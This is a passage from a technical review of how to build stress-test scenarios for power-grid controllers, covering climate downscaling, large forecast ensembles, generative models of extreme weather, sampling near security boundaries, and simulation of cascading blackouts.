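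Sup3rCC, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), is the largest effort of this kind for the United States. It turns daily climate data at 100 km resolution into hourly data at 4 km. The second generation contains 400 years of data from six climate models (*Second-generation downscaled earth system model data using generative machine learning*). According to NREL's *Sup3rCC Examples*, the first release had biased wind and solar averages and an imperfect daily cycle of wind. It could also exaggerate extreme events (Buster, 2025, *Downscaled Earth System Model Data for Resilient Energy System Planning*). The current version corrects the bias at both the coarse and the fine resolution.

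Buster tested Sup3rCC by coarsening reanalysis data for 2022, using the model to restore the detail, and comparing the result with a high-resolution weather dataset. For a winter storm, the structure and timing were similar, but the winds along the front were too weak. That error would matter to a controller, since a passing front can change wind output within an hour.

NREL warns that its Sup3rCC data cannot represent hurricanes, tornadoes or large thunderstorm systems, because the underlying climate models don't simulate them well. The data for 2015 reflect that year's climate but not its actual weather, so combining them with real electricity demand from 2015 could pair a simulated cold spell with demand from a mild day.

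### Forecasts as alternative histories

Weather forecasters run the same model many times from slightly different starting points. After a week or two, the runs have diverged so far that each is a plausible alternative to the actual weather. *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014) used nine years of archived ten-day forecasts, with 51 runs twice a day. If each run stands for six hours of weather, the archive amounts to 9 × 2 × 51 × 6/24 ≈ 230 years. These are isolated snapshots, so they can show how strong the wind gets but not how long a calm lasts.

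The UNSEEN method (short for "unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles") applies the idea to longer simulations. In *Unprecedented daily winter extremes for the UK energy sector*, Hutchins, Brayshaw and colleagues (2026) used ten-year forecasts that the UK's Met Office ran from the start of every November from 1960 to 2018. The 59 starting dates, with ten runs each and 11 winters per run, gave them about 6,500 simulated winters (the paper reports over 6,600), compared with 66 in the reanalysis. They removed the model's drift and adjusted the extremes to the climate of winter 2024–25. They then calculated each day's electricity demand from temperature and subtracted the output of today's wind farms.

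The estimated chance of a day with higher demand net of wind than any since 1961 was about 1 percent a year, or once in 103 years. In the 1960s it was ten times as high, because very cold days were more common. All the worst days had little wind, and temperature determined how bad they were. Based on the 66 observed winters alone, the estimate for the coldest day in 20 years is −4.3°C, with a range from −3.5 to −5.4°C.

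These probabilities are only as accurate as the model. To test it, Hutchins and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of 66 winters from the simulations and fitted a GEV distribution to each. The values fitted to the real winters fell within the middle 95 percent for both the coldest and the calmest days. But 66 winters leave the shape parameter uncertain by roughly ±0.2, so a model with a moderately wrong tail would often pass this test too.

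The results are also daily averages for the whole country. To use one of these days in a closed-loop test, a tester would have to add the variation within the day and divide demand and wind output among the substations.

### Huge ensembles from machine-learning weather models

Machine-learning weather models generate such ensembles with much less computation. Risser and colleagues used a neural network, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016, that produces a 15-day global forecast in about a minute. For each day of summer 2023, they made 7,424 forecasts by running 29 separately trained versions of the network from 256 starting points each (*Huge Ensembles Part II*, 2024). The data have a resolution of 25 km and six hours.

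With the ensemble, researchers can check extreme-value extrapolation against direct sampling. Risser and colleagues fitted a GEV distribution to 58 members and used it to predict the 99.9th percentile of the summer's maximum temperature. On average, the predictions were only 0.25°C below the full ensemble's value, but in some places they were 4°C too low. The 95 percent intervals were 2.7°C wide on average but contained the full ensemble's value in only 91.7 percent of places.

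The observed heat exceeded the range of a conventional 50-member ensemble in 5.8 percent of cases and that of the 7,424-member huge ensemble in 0.6 percent. If the real summer were just one more draw from the huge ensemble, it would be hotter than every member only about 0.013 percent of the time. The comparison suggests that even the huge ensemble produces too little extreme heat, although one summer is a small sample.

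Testers also can't use the ensemble to estimate how often such heat occurs. Every forecast starts from the actual weather of summer 2023, so the results show how much worse that summer could have been. Risser and colleagues note that estimating return periods would require more starting dates and longer forecasts.

### What NERC's extreme-temperature standard requires

A new North American standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1), requires the planners in each zone to agree on one heat event and one cold event. They must consider at least 40 years of temperature data and choose events that rank among the 20 most extreme by three-day average temperature.

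For each event, planners build a model of the future grid with load, generation and transmission limits that fit the temperature, and a second version with at least one changed assumption. They simulate the grid intact, after each single outage they expect to be severe, and after selected losses of two circuits on the same towers or a two-pole DC link. If the main version fails while intact or after a single outage, they must write a plan to correct the failure. They must repeat the study at least every five years.

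FERC (2025) approved the standard in February 2025, and it took effect on 1 April 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026). So far, planners only have to agree on who does what. The rules on choosing events and building models apply from April 2028, and the rules on running the simulations apply from April 2030 (Kang, *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, 2025). ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029.

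The standard sets a fairly low minimum. If the 20 most extreme conditions in 40 years are separate events, one at least as severe as the mildest of them occurs about every two years. Planners choose events by temperature alone, so a windless week with ordinary winter temperatures would not qualify. NERC built its library of events from 43 years of past weather, and FERC expects NERC to add projections of future weather.

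### Series from generative models

Generative models learn to produce series that resemble recorded ones, without simulating the atmosphere. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network turns random noise into a series while another learns to distinguish the result from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. *Model-Free Renewable Scenario Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied GANs to wind and solar power. Later versions specifically target extremes such as days with neither sun nor wind, according to the survey *Beyond the Norm* (2025).

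Normalising flows pass the noise through a chain of invertible functions, so one can calculate how probable any series is under the model. Diffusion models, like the one for outage sets described earlier, turn noise into data step by step.

Diffusion models can generate series at the time step of a controller. *Diff2SP* (2026), for example, uses one with five-minute wind, solar and load data from six zones of MISO, a grid operator in the central United States. But the data cover only two years, and the chance that two years contain a 1-in-50-year event is about 4 percent. *An LLM-Enabled Frequency-Aware Flow Diffusion Model for Natural-Language-Guided Power System Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that standard diffusion models also tend to smooth out fast fluctuations. A controller tested on their output may therefore face gentler ramps than it would on the grid.

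### Why Gaussian noise produces thin tails

Most generative models start from Gaussian noise, and this limits the extremes they can produce. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proved that a Lipschitz function cannot turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed data. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Neural networks with the usual activation functions have this property.

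For Gaussian noise Z, the argument takes two lines. The Lipschitz property gives |T(Z)| ≤ |T(0)| + K|Z|. The output can therefore exceed t only if |Z| exceeds (t − |T(0)|)/K, so

P(|T(Z)| > t) ≤ P(|Z| > (t − |T(0)|)/K)

The right-hand side is a Gaussian tail stretched by a factor of K. If T(0) = 0 and K is just large enough for this bound to equal 1 in 1,000 at t = 10, it matches a power law that exceeds t with probability t^(−3) at that point. At t = 20, the power law's probability is 1 in 8,000, while the network's is at most about 1 in 21 billion.

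A network with a larger K can imitate the power law further into the tail, but training encourages this only within the range of the data.

The theorem matters less for wind and solar output, which can't fall below zero or exceed installed capacity and so has no heavy tails. The greater difficulty with these series is that the training data contain so few bad weeks. The theorem could matter for rainfall or for the total energy shortfall during a long drought, if these have heavy tails.

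### Remedies for thin tails

One remedy is to start from heavier-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution and let the model learn how heavy the tails should be. Another is to add a final layer that stretches the tails according to extreme-value theory. Pachebat (2026) objects in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* that heavy-tailed noise can make training unstable, and that the extra layer requires an estimate of how heavy the tail is, and such estimates are notoriously unstable.

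Pachebat's alternative is to compress the data before training:

φ(x) = sign(x) × log(1 + |x|)

The transformation φ compresses large values, so 10, 100 and 1,000 become 2.4, 4.6 and 6.9, and a power-law tail becomes roughly exponential. A standard flow-matching model then trains on the compressed values. It is related to diffusion models and learns a velocity that moves noise towards data. Applying the inverse of φ returns the generated values to the original scale. A diagnostic checks whether each variable needs the transformation, and light-tailed variables are left unchanged.

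Pachebat compared the method with specialised alternatives on artificial data. The tests covered 144 configurations, with up to 100 variables, four degrees of tail heaviness and three kinds of dependence between variables. The method did best on the measures of extremes, including the average of the worst 1 percent, and was the only one with no severe divergence in 2,880 runs.

The transformation doesn't entirely remove the theorem's limit, although Pachebat describes it as circumventing the barrier. The inequality above also applies to the compressed values, so their tail is still at most Gaussian, which is lighter than exponential. After the inverse transformation, the tail is at most log-normal, which eventually falls off faster than any power law. But the network's slope now only needs to grow in proportion to the noise, so the network can follow the correct tail much further than before.

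The heaviness of the tail still has to be estimated from the largest values in the record, with the uncertainty of any extreme-value fit, because none of these methods adds information about it.

A tester can also condition the model on severity by labelling each training week with its residual load and then requesting severe weeks. This gives more variety among bad weeks, but the model has to extrapolate if the tester requests a week worse than any in the training data. The tester also has to estimate separately how often severe weeks occur. If a controller fails in 30 percent of generated weeks above the 10-year return level, and one such week occurs every ten years on average, the expected rate is 0.03 failures a year. An error in the return level leads directly to an error in this rate.

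### Checking a generated series

Matching the average and the spread at each site is not enough. The checks that matter for a stress test concern combinations.

How often extremes coincide across sites determines whether one region can help another. Suppose two wind regions each spend 18 days a year in the lowest 5 percent of their output. If they are independent, both are calm on the same day about once a year. If half of their calm days coincide, both are calm on nine days a year. The ordinary correlation coefficient can miss this difference because it depends mostly on ordinary days. *Bridging CORDEX and CMIP6* (2025) applies the same check to wind and solar together, counting days on which both are in their lowest 20 percent. There would be about 15 such days a year if the two were independent.

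How long low-output spells last determines whether batteries run out. If a calm day has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, only 0.2 percent of calm spells last ten days or more, compared with 4 percent if the chance is 70 percent. A generator that creates single days and joins them at random will therefore produce far too few long spells.

Temperature, demand, and wind and solar output also have to be consistent with each other. In the British results, the worst days are both calm and cold, but a tester who generates demand and wind separately will place most calm days in mild weather. The same temperatures and winds should determine which power plants fail and which lines come down.

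A stricter test than holding out random weeks is to leave the worst year out of the training data and check whether the generator ever produces anything as severe. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust any event it generates that is more severe than those in the full record.

### Weather that nobody has observed

A physical weather model can simulate a cold spell worse than any on record because the laws of motion and heat still apply. The model's biases may make such a spell too mild or too frequent, but testers can look for these biases in ordinary weather, where there is plenty of data. A generative model trained only on load and power series lacks this physical basis. It can recombine familiar patterns, but how far its extremes go beyond the record depends largely on its design.

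Machine-learning weather models fall in between. They learn how the weather changes from one step to the next using every day of the record, so they don't depend on a handful of extremes. The huge ensemble was not trained on the summer of 2023, yet it covered nearly all of that summer's heat. This is encouraging for heatwaves, but it doesn't show whether the models can produce a two-week winter calm.

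The two approaches work best together for testing a controller. A physical simulation can show how the cold spell unfolds and, with a method such as UNSEEN, help estimate how often it occurs. A generative model can add the five-minute fluctuations. If the controller fails on the combined series, the tester can say roughly how often to expect such weather. If it fails on a series from a generative model alone, the tester has found a possible weakness but still has to check that the weather could occur.

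## Sampling operating points near the security boundary

The most informative test cases lie near the security boundary, the surface that separates operating points where the grid survives the listed contingencies from those where it does not. In most hours of a weather year, the grid would survive any listed outage whatever the controller did, so simulating those hours reveals little about the controller. Some combinations of demand and generation also reveal little, because nobody could operate the grid under them.

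On the three-line grid, the boundary is a single number. After one outage the two remaining lines can carry 2 × 160 = 320 MW, so without corrective action the grid is N-1 secure up to that flow. A tester who didn't know this could simulate ten evenly spaced flows between 0 and 600 MW and locate the boundary to within about 55 MW. Ten rounds of halving the interval would locate it to within 0.6 MW. A real grid has hundreds of loads and generators, so its boundary is a surface in hundreds of dimensions and simple halving can't map it.

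Researchers developed most methods for finding the security boundary so they could train classifiers that predict from measurements whether an operating point is secure. Testing controllers also requires operating points near the boundary.

### Random points mostly miss

In *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018) checked every operating point of a small grid with 14 nodes and five generators. Varying the generators' output in steps of 1 MW gives about 2.5 million points for a single load profile. They required a damping ratio of at least 3 percent after the loss of any line on their list. The damping ratio measures how fast power swings die out after a small disturbance. At 3 percent, each swing is about 17 percent smaller than the one before, and at zero the swings never stop. Only 1,457 points, or 0.06 percent,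 came within a quarter of a percentage point of the 3 percent limit.

Drawing more random points can help, but it takes a lot of computation. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026) reports about 147 CPU hours of simulation for a dataset with 22 contingencies on a 68-node grid.

Many datasets also lack points on the insecure side of the boundary. According to *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025), the common approach is to vary every load by up to 50 percent around its nominal value and keep only the cases the solver can solve. Historical records have a similar gap because operators avoid insecure states.

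A classifier that scores well on random points can still perform poorly near the boundary. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, trained decision trees on points from a 162-node grid. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with false alarms and missed dangers. A tree trained on random points scored 0.98 on other random points but 0.42 on points within 0.1 percentage points of the damping limit.

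### Importance sampling of operating conditions

Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution that favours informative ones, then corrects for that bias. In *Efficient Database Generation for Decision Tree Based Power System Security Assessment*, Krishnan, McCalley and colleagues (2011) applied it to Brittany, a region of France that imports much of its power and comes close to voltage collapse in winter.

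The first stage locates the boundary region by raising the loads in several patterns until the voltage collapses. In about 20 such calculations, collapse occurred when total load in western France was between about 11,400 and 12,700 MW, and 24,000 simulations of random conditions were consistent with this range. The second stage draws training cases mainly from historical load patterns in that range, using a copula to preserve the correlations between loads. Patterns that are common in the records therefore stay common among the boundary cases.

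The method depends on finding enough boundary points at the start. Giraud and colleagues tried a simple version on a 39-node grid, where only 110 of 4,000 random points were near the boundary. They fitted a normal distribution to the feasible ones, narrowed it and drew 10,000 more points, but only 26 percent of the resulting dataset was near the boundary, compared with 13 percent on the 162-node grid. A normal distribution concentrates points around one center, so it poorly fits a surface that bends around the secure region.

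### Cutting away impossible points and walking to the boundary

Thams and colleagues don't need any boundary points to start with. Their program works as follows:

1. Draw a dispatch (a set of generator outputs) and find the closest one that satisfies a convex relaxation of the AC equations. The relaxation loosens the equations so that the solutions form a set without dents or holes, which a solver can search reliably. This set contains every truly feasible dispatch. If its closest point is 50 MW away, every dispatch within 50 MW is infeasible, and the program deletes them all.
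2. Draw starting points from the space that remains. For each, pick the outage that is probably the worst and compute the damping ratio after it.
3. Change the generator outputs in the direction that moves the damping ratio towards 3 percent fastest. Take large steps far from the boundary and small ones near it. On arrival, evaluate the neighbouring points too, and continue along the boundary region one generator at a time.
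4. Check all secure and nearly secure points against every outage on the list.

On the 14-node grid, the first step removed up to 70 percent of the candidates. The program found all 1,457 boundary points in 3.8 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for importance sampling and 556 for checking every point. On a 162-node grid, which has about 10^30 candidates, it found 183,295 boundary points in 37 hours, with the final check taking two thirds of that time. Importance sampling found 901 in about 37 hours. The paper calls this a difference of three orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 200.

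A later version, *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (2019), removes more space per calculation. Because the relaxed set is convex, the program can draw a plane through the closest relaxed point, at right angles to the line from the tested dispatch, and discard everything on the tested dispatch's side. Giraud and colleagues combined these cuts with the walks in an open toolbox and compared it with the alternatives:

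| Sampling method | Near the boundary, 39 nodes | Near the boundary, 162 nodes | F1 on random points, 162 nodes | F1 at the boundary, 162 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 26% | 13% | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Cuts and walks | 85% | 79% | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The tree trained on boundary points did at least as well on random points as the others, even though it had seen few easy cases. However, the boundary test points came from the same method as its training data, which gives it some advantage. A dataset with a large share of boundary points may also fail to cover the whole boundary, and Giraud and colleagues' plots show stretches that the walks missed. Their toolbox, unlike the 2018 program, does not yet simulate outages.

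The first step of the 2018 program can discard operating points that a controller could make secure, because it includes the five worst outages and assumes that nobody adjusts the generators after them. On the three-line grid, it would discard a flow of 330 MW, even though 10 MW of quick redispatch makes that flow secure. A controller is most useful at flows just above 320 MW, so a tester should either cut away only the points that are infeasible with the grid intact or allow corrective actions in the relaxation.

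### Letting a model choose the next simulation

In active learning, a program trains a model on a few simulations, uses it to choose the most informative next ones, and repeats. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Active Learning for Solvability Prediction in Power Systems*, trained a neural network to predict whether the AC equations have a solution on a 39-node grid. They first varied only two loads. The program started with 100 random cases and added ten at a time, choosing those where the network's predicted probabilities of "solvable" and "unsolvable" were closest. It reached 95.3 percent accuracy after 170 cases, while random selection reached 94.6 percent after 400. When they varied all 57 inputs, the advantage over random selection was about 5 percent.

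A yes-or-no label is of little help when failures are so rare that the first cases contain none. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework*, use a margin instead: how much longer a short circuit could last before the generators lose synchronism. Their model is Kriging, a form of interpolation that gives a predicted margin μ and an uncertainty σ for every point. The program simulates the points with the smallest

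U = |μ| / σ

The program adds points that the model places near the security boundary or where its predictions are uncertain. It starts with about 50 cases and adds at most 390, whereas the benchmark for each contingency took 100,000 simulations. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than a neural network trained on ten times as much data. The program stops when its estimate of the failure probability has barely changed for five rounds, but the estimate can settle on a wrong value if the model predicts with high confidence that an unexplored pocket of failures is safe.

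*Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search for systems of up to four inverters. The search needs at most 220 simulations, compared with 1,600 for an exhaustive study of a single inverter.

### Datasets from optimal power flow

Another family of datasets consists of optimal power flow solutions, the cheapest dispatches that respect the grid's limits. *OPF-Learn* (Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam, 2021) samples load profiles uniformly from a convex set that contains all the feasible ones, and shrinks the set whenever a profile is infeasible. The resulting data cover many different combinations of binding limits, such as a line at capacity and a voltage at its minimum. *Scalable Bilevel Optimization for Generating Maximally Representative OPF Datasets* (2023) instead searches for loads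 whose optimal solutions are as far apart as possible.

These points are near a boundary, but it may be the wrong one for a stress test. If the optimisation ignores outages, the cheapest dispatch on the three-line grid could load every line exactly to its limit and send 480 MW to the city, which is 160 MW beyond the N-1 boundary.

The newest datasets and generators differ in how well they cover the boundary:

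- *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) has 20,000 simulated scenarios on a 9-node grid. It spreads load and generation levels almost evenly, and stable and unstable cases overlap over a broad range.
- *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) describes a model that generates operating points for a requested load level and number of running generators, including on grids with one or two lines out. The dataset behind it has 8,133 cases from 81 grid families, 7,319 of them for training and the rest for validation, but it includes only cases that the solver could solve.
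- Tran and colleagues train their diffusion model entirely on boundary points. For grids of 6 to 118 nodes, they vary the loads at random, remove one line and raise the load until the voltage is about to collapse.

### Which error rate to quote

A database full of boundary points exaggerates how often a model will be wrong in operation. Suppose a model errs on 10 percent of boundary points and 0.01 percent of all others. If half of the database consists of boundary points, the measured error rate is

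0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 5.0%

If only 1 percent of operating points in real operation are near the boundary, the error rate there is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.11%

The 5 percent figure is suitable for comparing two models on the same database, but it has no meaning outside that database because a different mix of operating points would change it. The 0.11 percent figure is the better estimate of errors in operation, if the 1 percent share is right. With a decision every five minutes, it amounts to about 115 errors a year. Anyone who quotes it should also give the 10 percent figure, because an operator on a stressed day needs to know that the model is wrong one time in ten near the boundary.

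In *Importance Sampling Based Intelligent Test Set Generation for Validating Operating Rules*, Krishnan and McCalley (2013) built enriched test sets for operating rules meant to prevent voltage collapse in western France. They estimated the rules' error rates with good accuracy and less computation than usual.

Reweighting gives errors on easy cases a large influence on the estimate. In the example, each boundary case gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each easy case 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one error on an easy case counts as much as 99 errors at the boundary. A database of 10,000 cases would contain 5,000 easy ones, with an expected 0.5 errors among them. The estimate then depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include such an error. A separate, much larger set of random cases would give a better measure of the error rate on easy cases.

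Nobody knows how likely the directed walks were to find each point, so a tester can weight the boundary group only as a whole. The 10 percent then applies to the stretches of boundary that the walks reached, which may not be the ones that the grid approaches in practice.

### Operating points that the controller creates

All these weights assume that future operating points will resemble those in the records. But a controller's own actions affect which points it meets.

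If a learned controller opens one line of the three-line grid, as in the earlier example, the boundary falls from 320 to 160 MW. A flow of 300 MW, which was 20 MW inside the boundary, is now 140 MW beyond it. If operators have always kept all three lines in service, a database that follows their practice doesn't contain this state, however densely it samples around 320 MW.

The controller can also change how often the grid is near the boundary. If it cuts costs by using up spare capacity and the share of boundary points rises from 1 to 20 percent, the error rate in the example rises from 0.11 to 2.0 percent, although the model hasn't changed.

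In *Transient Stability-Constrained OPF*, Garcia, LoGiudice and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to compute the cheapest dispatch for 960 random load patterns on a 37-node model of Hawaii, then simulated the loss of the largest generator. The frequency fell below their limit of 58.5 Hz in 12.8 percent of cases. They then trained a neural network to predict stability and restricted the optimiser to dispatches it predicted to be stable.

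Garcia and colleagues warn against testing such a network only on random inputs, because the optimiser may pick dispatches from regions where the network is poorly trained. The risk is greater than for random errors, since an unstable dispatch that the network wrongly accepts may well be cheaper than a stable one. They therefore used the optimiser to generate training data. In each round, it searched for the feasible dispatches where the current network was most uncertain, and the simulator labelled them. Thirty rounds produced 15,000 cases in 9 to 14 hours. All 960 final dispatches were stable when the network received every generator output and every load as inputs and used a strict threshold. When it received only the net power at each node, 4.6 percent were still unstable.

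To adapt this idea to a learned controller, a tester can run the controller in closed loop, record the states it reaches, and start the boundary search from those states. A retrained controller may reach different states, so the tester has to repeat the search after each retraining.

The boundary also depends on the controller, because a scenario is secure only if the grid survives with the controller acting. Walks that follow a gradient may fail because one more megawatt of demand can make the controller choose a different switching action and turn a safe outcome into a blackout. Bisecting between a scenario that the grid survives and one that it doesn't still works, though it finds only one of possibly many boundaries.

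Searching from arbitrary operating points may start the controller in a state it would never have reached. Before counting a failure there, the tester should check that the controller can reach that state from an ordinary day.

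## Simulating cascades that end in blackouts

Two operating points can be equally far beyond the security boundary, yet after an outage the grid may lose only one overloaded line at the first, while half a country loses power at the second. Testers distinguish such points by simulating the cascade, the sequence of outages in which earlier losses cause later ones.

### One cascade, step by step

Suppose the city on the three-line grid now uses 400 MW and has a power plant that produces 100 MW. The other 300 MW comes over the three lines from the generating region, where plants produce 500 MW and customers use 200 MW. A simple simulator handles the loss of two lines as follows:

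1. Remove the two lines and recalculate the flows. The third line now carries 300 MW, far above its limit of 160 MW.
2. Trip every overloaded line, in this case the third, and recalculate. Repeat until no line is overloaded.
3. Look for islands, which are parts of the grid with no remaining connection between them. The city and the generating region are now separate islands.
4. Balance each island. The region's plants cut their output by 300 MW. The city's plant can add perhaps 5 MW in the first minute, so the simulator disconnects 295 MW of customers.
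5. Add up the lost load, which is 295 MW.

The result depends heavily on the fourth step. Nazari and Varmazyari (2026), in *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, keep the power on only in the island that contains the slack bus. If that node is in the generating region, the whole city goes dark and the loss is 400 MW. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, instead calculate how fast the frequency would change in each island:

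rate of change = 50 Hz × imbalance / (2 × E)

where E is the energy stored in the island's rotating machines. If the rate exceeds 1 Hz per second, they assume that the whole island blacks out, because load shedding may come too late to save it. Suppose the machines store 600 megawatt-seconds in the city and 3,000 in the region. The rates are then 12.5 and 2.5 Hz per second, both islands fail, and the loss is 600 MW. One outage can therefore cause a blackout of 295, 400 or 600 MW, depending on the rule.

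### Mechanisms included and left out

*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2016) lists three kinds of cascade that NERC required utilities to study at the time: overloads, generators that fall out of synchronism, and voltage collapse. Most simulators are quasi-steady-state models, which jump from one steady power flow to the next without simulating the seconds in between. According to *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Cotilla-Sanchez, 2024), these models can handle only overloads, and the other two kinds need at least some dynamic modelling.

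OPA is one of the oldest quasi-steady models. At each step, it solves a DC power flow, moves generation and sheds load to relieve overloads, and randomly trips some of the lines still at their limits. It also simulates years of slow change, in which demand grows and engineers strengthen lines that failed in blackouts.

Hidden-failure models simulate defects in protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when they detect a fault. A defect can go unnoticed for years until a nearby fault causes the relay to disconnect a healthy line. The models therefore give every line connected to a tripped line a small chance of tripping too. This mechanism is important because relays played a part in most major disturbances, according to a NERC finding cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Large Scale Power Grids* (2022).

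DCSIMSEP, which Rezaei and colleagues used for their risk estimates, follows steps much like the five above. COSMIC is a dynamic simulator that builds on the same code. It solves differential equations for the generators together with the network equations, while checking whether a relay should act or the grid has split (*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, 2014).

| Model | Includes | Leaves out |
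|---|---|---|
| OPA | DC flows, overload trips, redispatch, load shedding, slow grid growth | Voltage, generator dynamics |
| Hidden-failure models | DC flows, overload trips, faulty relays | Voltage, generator dynamics |
| DCSIMSEP | DC flows, overload relays, islands and their balancing | Voltage, generator dynamics |
| AC quasi-steady models, such as Manchester and TRELSS | AC flows, overloads, voltage problems | Loss of synchronism, fast frequency changes |
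| COSMIC | AC flows, generator dynamics, relays for overload, distance, voltage and frequency | Hidden relay defects, human decisions |

A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. Bialek and colleagues point out that each added mechanism requires assumptions about how equipment behaves under extreme conditions that engineers have rarely observed.

### How well the simulators agree

Small differences between simulators can change the course of a cascade. If one simulator puts a line at 99 percent of its limit and another puts it at 101 percent, only the second trips the line, and everything that follows may differ. Bialek and colleagues therefore consider it too strict to require a simulator to reproduce a real blackout line by line. They recommend also comparing statistics over many cascades.

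They also review a test on a model of the Italian grid that compared a quasi-steady tool called PRACTICE with a detailed time-domain simulation. The two matched well in the early stages of a cascade, when slow overloads dominated, but not later.

*Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2018) compares several widely used quasi-steady tools on the same test grid, RTS-96, by expected lost load, the distributions of lost load and lost lines, and the lines each identified as critical. The results showed common trends, but they differed enough that an engineer's choice of tool could change the recommendations. Cotilla-Sanchez notes that some of the tools trip many more lines than others, and questions whether a simulation is still meaningful after 100 of the grid's 120 lines have tripped.

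Cotilla-Sanchez ran DCSIMSEP and COSMIC on the same grid, starting from outages of all 7,140 pairs of lines and an equal number of random triples. Their distributions of lost load were similar for small blackouts but diverged for medium and large ones, where COSMIC's has a heavier tail.

To compare the paths, Cotilla-Sanchez divided the number of lines that tripped in both simulators by the number that tripped in at least one. For example, if one simulator trips lines 5, 8 and 12 and the other trips lines 8, 12 and 20, the agreement is 2/4 = 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.56 for 26 cascades that started with two lost lines, but only 0.17 for 77 cascades that started with three. Two lists of equal length with an agreement of 0.17 have about 29 percent of their lines in common. Agreement may be even lower between tools from different teams, because these two simulators share code and he matched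 their overload relays.

These averages cover only 103 cascades from 14,280 runs. Researchers who need more long cascades can use methods such as splitting or sequential importance sampling.

The simulators agreed much more closely on which lines are critical overall. The ten lines that most often started cascades in DCSIMSEP were all among COSMIC's top 13, and four of the five lines that most often failed later were the same in both. A tester can therefore use either simulator to choose which outages to start with. But whether a controller survives a particular cascade may depend on the simulator, so tests should cover many cascades and preferably use more than one simulator.

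### Blackout sizes and the power law

Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, analysed North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, of which 578 had complete data on size. For large blackouts, they found a power law with an exponent of 1, so the chance of losing more than x megawatts is proportional to 1/x. If one blackout in 10 exceeds 1,000 MW, one in 100 exceeds 10,000 MW. With an exponential distribution, only one in 10 billion would exceed 10,000 MW.

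Weron and Simonsen conclude that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. That doesn't follow from the exponent alone. If the chance of exceeding x is c/x, blackouts between a and b megawatts contribute

c × ln(b/a)

to the average loss, so those between 1,000 and 10,000 MW contribute exactly as much as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. Large blackouts dominate only if their cost grows faster than the megawatts lost, for example because they also last longer. Either way, a test that stops after the first few trips misses a large part of the risk.

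Bialek and colleagues consider a simulator invalid for long cascades if it can't at least roughly reproduce this heavy tail. On a 1,553-node model of the western North American grid, OPA's distributions of blackout size and line outages agreed reasonably well with the records. Bialek and colleagues attribute this agreement to OPA's slow feedback, in which the grid is upgraded in response to blackouts.

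The theory behind that feedback, self-organised criticality, is that a grid drifts towards the edge of collapse by itself. Weron and Simonsen dispute it because the times between blackouts vary more than it predicts. But they also found that about 30 percent of blackouts happen in July and August, and such a seasonal pattern alone would make those times more variable, so their objection doesn't rule out the feedback.

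On RTS-96, DCSIMSEP's distribution of blackout sizes has a slope similar to the historical one for medium and large blackouts. This is weak evidence, because Cotilla-Sanchez had to rescale the historical data to fit the small grid. In addition, half of his starting outages were triples, while the Bonneville records contain three double outages for every triple, and a different mix would change the distribution.

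The severity of a cascade also depends on the operating point before the outage. Stankovski, Gjorgiev and colleagues (2026), in *A day-ahead market model for power systems*, ran 18,000 cascade simulations for each of several ways of scheduling power plants on a 118-node grid. When a simulated electricity market set the schedule, the total lost load was 64 percent higher than with optimal power flow, although fewer lines failed. Counting tripped lines would therefore have made the market schedule look safer. Rezaei and colleagues found that the risk of a cascade can be higher at lower demand, so peak hours are not always the worst.

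### Splits in a future European grid

In a March 2026 study, Titz and colleagues applied the 1 Hz per second rule to the European grid. They used a cost-minimising model to plan power plants and storage for several levels of carbon emissions, and made the grid N-1 secure in every three-hour step of a year. They then simulated the loss of every pair of circuits whose failure would not trivially cut off part of the grid, about 1.1 billion cases per emission level.

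As emissions fell from 58 percent of their 1990 level (close to today's) to zero, blackouts became about ten times as frequent, and those that cut off at least 80 percent of the load became about a hundred times as frequent. Power travels further in a grid with more wind and solar plants, so more lines run near their limits. There are also fewer heavy rotating machines to slow a change in frequency. The energy stored in these machines never falls below 367 gigawatt-seconds in today's system, but it can drop to 180 with zero emissions. An island with an imbalance of 10 GW needs at least 250 gigawatt-seconds to meet the 1 Hz per second rule.

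These increases assume that nobody builds transmission lines or adds other sources of inertia. They also assume that two circuits have already failed, with all pairs equally likely. The simulation trips every overloaded line immediately and ignores voltage, although Titz and colleagues note that voltage problems were the main trigger of the 2025 Iberian blackout.

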